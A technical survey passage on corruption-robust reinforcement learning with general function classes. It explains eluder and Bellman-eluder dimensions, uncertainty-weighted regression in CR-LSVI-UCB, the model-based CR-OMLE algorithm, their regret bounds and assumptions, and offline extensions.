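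Di and Gu also achieve a rate of d√K + dC when the true rewards change arbitrarily from round to round and a strong adversary corrupts the learner's observations of them. Importance weighting fails in this setting because the adversary can wait until the learner draws a rare action and then corrupt that observation, which gets the most weight. Their algorithm instead computes a radius for every action and uses it to limit the influence of each observation. To reach this rate for general action sets, the algorithm has to work through a number of actions exponential in d, and Di and Gu leave open whether an efficient algorithm can match the rate.

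## General function classes: weighting by uncertainty, 2021 to 2026

Practical systems usually estimate values with neural networks or other nonlinear functions. The weighting that restored regret of order √K + C in linear models relies on a matrix formula for uncertainty, which nonlinear functions lack, so extending the method required a new definition of uncertainty. With nonlinear functions, unlike linear models, the exploration bonuses can also be too varied to analyse.

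### Two measures of a function class

Suppose a learner chooses one of 1,000 boxes each round. At most one box gives a reward of 1, and the rest give 0. The learner's function class then has 1,001 candidates, one for each box that might give the reward and one in which no box does.

The covering number N is the size of the smallest set of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of some member of the set at every input. For the boxes, N is 1,001 for any ε below 1/2. Regret bounds contain only the logarithm of N, here about 6.9, which reflects the extra data a learner needs to be right about all candidates at once.

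The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures how long a class can keep surprising the learner. An input z depends on a set of earlier inputs, at precision ε, if any two functions f and g in the class with

√(Σ (f(z_i) − g(z_i))²) ≤ ε

on the earlier inputs also satisfy |f(z) − g(z)| ≤ ε. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no input depends on those before it, for one fixed precision of at least ε. Finding 999 boxes empty doesn't settle what the last one contains, so the boxes have eluder dimension 1,000.

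By contrast, for the functions θx, with θ and x both between −1 and 1, an input can be independent of earlier ones only if its square exceeds the sum of their squares, so the squares have to roughly double each time. For ε = 0.01, the longest sequence has 17 inputs, and 100 functions are enough to cover the class. In general, the eluder dimension is about d for a linear class with d features, up to logarithmic factors, and about d² for quadratic functions of the features.

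Neural networks can behave like the boxes. One example is a single unit that computes max(0, 2w·x − 1), where the weight vector w has length at most 1. If w and x are unit vectors, the output is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at least 60 degrees apart. In 24 dimensions, 196,560 unit vectors can all be at least 60 degrees apart from each other, and each acts as a separate box. This class therefore has an eluder dimension of at least 196,560, although it has only 24 parameters. Bounds that contain the eluder dimension cover some nonlinear classes, but they give little information about neural networks in general.

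### The starting point: COBE + GOLF

Wei and colleagues gave the first corruption-robust guarantee for general function classes in 2021. They applied COBE, their method for choosing among guesses for C, to a robust version of the GOLF algorithm (Chi Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021).

GOLF keeps a set of candidate Q-functions. To stay in the set, a candidate must predict the observed rewards plus its own values at the next states almost as well as any other function in the class could. Before each episode, GOLF picks the candidate with the highest value at the initial state and plays its greedy policy.

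Its guarantee depends on the Bellman-eluder dimension, which replaces the candidates in the eluder dimension with their Bellman errors, the amounts by which they violate the Bellman equation. The Bellman-eluder dimension also allows sequences of distributions over states and actions, such as those that policies generate, and depends on whether a small average error on the earlier distributions implies a small average error on the next.

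If one of the 1,000 boxes opens at random, whatever the agent does, then every policy produces the same distribution over boxes. The Bellman-eluder dimension is therefore at most 1, although the eluder dimension of the class is still 1,000. The Bellman-eluder dimension does not count uncertainty that the agent cannot explore by changing its policy, so it covers more problems than the eluder dimension does.

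COBE + GOLF has regret of order √K + C_rms, ignoring other factors. When each episode's corruption is bounded, this is at most of order √((1 + C)K), the same rate as the efficient least-squares method in linear MDPs. But GOLF is computationally intractable in general. The learner has to maximise the value at the start while satisfying conditions that link each step's values to those of the next, so it cannot work backwards one step at a time. Wei and colleagues left open whether regret of order √K + C was possible.

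### Uncertainty as disagreement

Ye and colleagues reached this rate for classes with a small eluder dimension. Their algorithm, CR-LSVI-UCB, works backwards like LSVI-UCB and needs to know C. It measures the uncertainty of a state-action pair z by how much functions that nearly agree on past data can disagree at z:

u(z) = max |f(z) − f̂(z)| / √(λ + Σ weight_i (f(z_i) − f̂(z_i))²).

Here f̂ is the current fit, the maximum is over all functions f the learner has not ruled out, and λ is a constant. The uncertainty is high if some plausible function differs from the fit at z but nearly matches it on past samples. For linear functions, this is essentially the matrix formula √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

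In each episode, the learner does the following:

1. Starting from the last step, it forms a target for every past sample, as LSVI-UCB does.
2. It fits f̂ to these targets by weighted least squares, using only functions that have survived so far.
3. It keeps the functions whose weighted squared distance from f̂ on past samples is at most about β².
4. It estimates the value of each state and action as f̂ + βu, capped at 1, and moves to the previous step.
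5. It plays the greedy policy for the whole episode and gives each new sample the weight min{1, α/u(z)}.

The bonus βu encourages the agent to visit state-action pairs with high uncertainty, while the weight limits how much the data collected there influence its estimates.

The learner can use the same weights in a single-step problem like the boxes. The theorem sets λ = ln N and α = √(ln N)/C. An unopened box has uncertainty 1/√(ln N), so its first sample gets a weight of (ln N)/C, which is 0.069 for C = 100. If β is αC + √(ln N), with constants set to 1, the learner needs about 250 openings to rule out a box that always seems empty. An adversary with 100 units of corruption can fake only 100 of them. The number of rounds needed to check all the boxes this way is proportional to the eluder dimension times the corruption, or 1,000 × C.

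Without weights, the learner would have to enlarge β² by about C to keep the true function in the set, and the regret would contain a √(CK) term. Ye and colleagues give the unweighted method's regret term as C√K, but their radius implies the smaller √(CK).

### Why the weights keep β small

Corruption of size c_i in sample i can shift the comparison between the true function and a later fit by about

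weight_i × c_i × (the difference between the two functions at z_i).

The learner only removes functions from its set, so both functions were in the set when sample i arrived. Each therefore differed from the fit at that time by at most about β·u(z_i). The weight is at most α/u(z_i), so the uncertainty cancels and sample i's corruption contributes at most about αβc_i. The total over all samples is at most of order αβC. A radius β of order √(ln N) + αC is enough to cover both noise and corruption, and the choice of α makes both terms of order √(ln N).

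The remaining step, as in the linear proof, is to bound the sum of weight·u² over all samples. This is easy in a linear model because half of a linear function is still linear, so a sample with reduced weight is equivalent to an ordinary sample with a shorter feature vector. General classes don't have this property. In the box problem, for example, no candidate assigns a box half a prize.

Ye and colleagues get around this by grouping samples whose weights are almost equal:

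1. For each sample, they take the function that attains the maximum in u and square its disagreement with the fit. They sort the samples by this number into groups from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2 and so on, down to λ/K. A million rounds of the box problem give about 17 groups. Samples below λ/K add at most 1 to the total.
2. The denominator of u always lies between √(ln N) and a constant multiple of it. Samples in the same group therefore have nearly the same uncertainty and nearly the same weight, so the weights almost cancel in the ratio that defines weight·u².
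3. Within a group, they put each sample into the first bin whose contents it does not depend on. By definition, no bin can hold more samples than the eluder dimension.
4. A sample in bin j depends on the contents of all j − 1 earlier bins. Two functions that disagree about this sample must also have disagreed noticeably within each of those bins, so weight·u² is at most of order 1/j.

Each group therefore adds about the eluder dimension times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows only logarithmically. The full sum is of order

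dimension × log₂(K/λ) × ln K.

### When there are too many possible bonuses

As with LSVI-UCB, the proof for a problem with several steps must cover every value function the algorithm might produce, including its bonus. A d × d matrix determines the bonus in a linear model, but in a general class the bonus may depend on every past sample separately. The logarithm of the covering number N can then grow in proportion to K, so a regret term of the form √(K ln N) can grow linearly in K.

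Ye and colleagues offer two remedies. The first applies when each function in the class is a linear combination of features, possibly infinitely many, in a Hilbert space. The class's effective dimension d(ε) is the number of features left after discarding those whose squares sum to at most ε at every input. The logarithm of the bonus class's covering number is of order d(ε)², up to logarithmic factors, because a d(ε) × d(ε) matrix for the remaining features approximately determines the bonus.

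The proof requires ε = (γ²/46ρ)², where γ is the accuracy of the cover and ρ bounds the size of the matrix. For γ = 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 10⁶, this is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰. If the square of the j-th feature is at most 2⁻ʲ, 131 features are enough. If it shrinks only as fast as 1/j², the number needed is on the order of 10³⁹. The remedy is therefore useful only when the features shrink quickly.

The second remedy computes the bonus from a small core set of samples. Ruosong Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang developed this technique in 2020 for uncorrupted problems. A sample's sensitivity is the largest share it can have of the total weighted disagreement between any two functions. The learner keeps samples at random, favouring those with high sensitivity. If it has opened one box a thousand times at full weight, each of these samples accounts for about a thousandth of the disagreement about that box, so a few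 of them can represent the rest.

The bound on weighted uncertainties also limits the sum of the sensitivities to about the eluder dimension, which keeps the core set small. With high probability, the original bonus is at most √2 times the new one, so the new bonus still produces optimistic estimates after a small adjustment. This method needs a finite cover of the state-action pairs themselves. It also makes the leading term of the regret grow linearly with the eluder dimension instead of with its square root.

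### The bound and what it assumes

With total rewards of at most 1 per episode, CR-LSVI-UCB has regret of order

√(K·H·dim·ln N) + C·dim,

up to logarithmic factors and with high probability. Here dim is the sum of the eluder dimensions over the H steps, and N covers both the value functions and the bonuses. C limits the corruption at each step of the episode separately, so the total over all steps can be as high as HC.

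In a finite MDP where the class contains every possible function, dim is HSA and ln N is about SA, so the leading term is H·SA√K. Counting only the factors of S and A, this is √(SA) times the bound for Robust UCBVI, or about 3.2 times in the river example.

The theorem also needs a strong form of completeness. Applying the uncorrupted Bellman operator once to any next-step function with values between 0 and 1, even one outside the class, must produce a function in the class. The usual version requires this only for next-step functions in the class, but here the estimates include bonuses, which may lie outside it. Finite and linear MDPs satisfy the condition automatically. For other classes it is restrictive, because a richer class has a larger dimension and a smaller one may not be complete.

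The algorithm is efficient only if the learner can solve the weighted regressions efficiently.

### Unknown corruption and strong adversaries

If C is unknown, the designer can replace it with a threshold C̄ when setting α. The regret bound then contains C̄ instead of C as long as the true corruption is at most C̄. If the corruption is higher, the only guarantee is the trivial bound of K. These bounds hold even against a strong adversary.

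If we set C̄ = √K and ignore the other factors, regret stays of order √K for all corruption up to √K. No algorithm can do much better against a strong adversary, by He and colleagues' lower bound for linear bandits.

Against a weak adversary, Ye and colleagues run their algorithm under COBE and get the same bound as when C is known. This also gives an efficient method for linear MDPs, with regret of order √K + C for unknown corruption. The table compares the worst-case bounds for a million episodes with at most one unit of corruption per episode, leaving out the other factors.

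| Method for unknown C | Adversary | C = 100 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COBE + GOLF | Weak | 11,000 | 101,000 |
| CR-LSVI-UCB with C̄ = √K | Strong | 2,000 | No useful bound |
| COBE + CR-LSVI-UCB | Weak | 1,100 | 11,000 |

COBE + GOLF still covers problems that the other two methods do not, because the Bellman-eluder dimension can be small even when the eluder dimension is large. It is unclear whether anyone has since achieved √K + C for this wider class.

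### CR-OMLE: learning the transitions directly

The methods described so far for linear and general classes all estimate values. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) presents an algorithm that instead learns the transition probabilities from a class of candidate models. It assumes that the rewards are known and that the class contains the true model. Completeness is unnecessary because the learner can compute values from a model instead of fitting them with a separate function class.

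The algorithm, CR-OMLE (corruption-robust optimistic maximum likelihood estimation), does the following in each episode:

1. Among the models it has not ruled out, it picks the one whose best policy promises the highest value at the initial state, and plays that policy.
2. It computes the uncertainty u of each new sample with the same kind of ratio as CR-LSVI-UCB, but measures disagreement by the total variation distance between two models' next-state distributions, which is half the L1 distance. The sample's weight is again min{1, α/u}.
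3. It finds the model with the highest weighted log-likelihood, the sum of each sample's weight times the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed next state.
4. It keeps the models whose weighted log-likelihood is within β² of this maximum at every step of the episode.

The algorithm achieves optimism by choosing the most favourable model, so it adds no bonus and avoids the problem of covering a bonus class. But it has to search through the models. According to the paper, this takes order MKH computation for M models, and the method is inefficient for complicated classes.

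The relevant dimension is again an eluder dimension, with disagreement measured in total variation distance. Suppose the learner knows that moving right in the river succeeds with the same unknown probability in every state. It can then use data from one state to estimate the probability in all of them, so the dimension is 1 regardless of the river's length.

### Corruption as a ratio of probabilities

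The weighting argument works for squared errors because the effect of a corrupted sample is the product of its corruption and the difference between two functions, and the weight cancels that difference. The argument does not carry over directly to likelihoods because the logarithm of a likelihood ratio does not factor this way.

CR-OMLE's analysis therefore uses a different measure of corruption. For the state and action the agent actually visits, it is the largest relative change in the probability of any next state:

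c = max |P_corrupted(s′)/P(s′) − 1|.

Each probability then changes by at most c times its original value. This limits the expected effect on the log-likelihood to roughly c times the distance between the models, and the weights can cancel that distance as before. Summing these changes over episodes gives a total for each step of the episode, and C is the largest of these totals.

This measure can be much larger than the L1 distance. If the adversary lowers the probability of moving right in the river from 0.8 to 0.6, the L1 distance is 0.4, but the probability of slipping back doubles, so c is 1. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.011 gives a c of 10, although the L1 distance is 0.02. The adversary also cannot send the agent to a state that is impossible in the nominal MDP, so it cannot interfere with moving left in the river, which always works.

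Similarly, no probability in any candidate model may differ from the true one by more than a factor of B. If the true chance of moving right is 0.8 and one candidate puts it at 0.01, B must be at least 80. Without such a limit, a single unlikely observation could change a log-likelihood by an arbitrary amount.

With M models and eluder dimension D, the regret is of order

H·log B·√(K·D·log M) + H·D·C,

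up to logarithmic factors. In a linear MDP, D is about d, so the corruption term is HdC. The paper proves that any algorithm must have an expected regret of at least (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64 on some instance, even if it knows C, once K is large enough compared with dCH + H². In the hard instance, the four-state MDP described earlier, the adversary can spend C units at each of H − 2 steps. The factor H therefore reflects how C is counted: measured against the total over all steps, the unavoidable loss is of order d per unit of corruption.

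When C is unknown, CR-OMLE uses a threshold C̄, as CR-LSVI-UCB does. Setting C̄ to √(K·log M/D) preserves the uncorrupted rate, up to logarithms, for all corruption up to C̄. The paper leaves open whether COBE could remove the need for a threshold against a weak adversary.

### Weighting without exploration

The same paper applies the weights to offline learning, where the agent receives K recorded episodes and cannot collect more. The agent must avoid policies that look good only because the data barely cover them, so the algorithm replaces optimism with pessimism. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across the plausible models.

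The recorded samples don't have to be weighted in the order they arrived. The algorithm instead starts with full weights, recomputes all of them from the whole dataset, and repeats until no weight falls by more than a factor of two. If the data cover the environment with a coefficient κ, which is larger for better coverage, the policy's value is below the optimum by at most order

H·log B·√(log M/(Kκ)) + CH/(Kκ).

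Here 1/κ replaces the eluder dimension. An exploring agent can gather the samples it lacks, so its loss depends on the complexity of the model class, whereas an offline agent's loss depends on what its dataset covers.

### From the theory to a usable method

Computing the uncertainty exactly requires searching the whole class for the function or model that disagrees most. For CR-OMLE, the paper suggests approximating it by training several models independently from different random seeds and using the spread of their predictions, but leaves developing this method to future work.

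Neither paper reports experiments with these online algorithms, so we don't know how well the weights protect a learner that can only estimate its uncertainty. The guarantees require weights that are correct up to a constant factor. Independently trained networks may make similar predictions where none of them has enough data. A learner that estimates uncertainty from their disagreement would then give full weight to the samples an adversary can exploit most.
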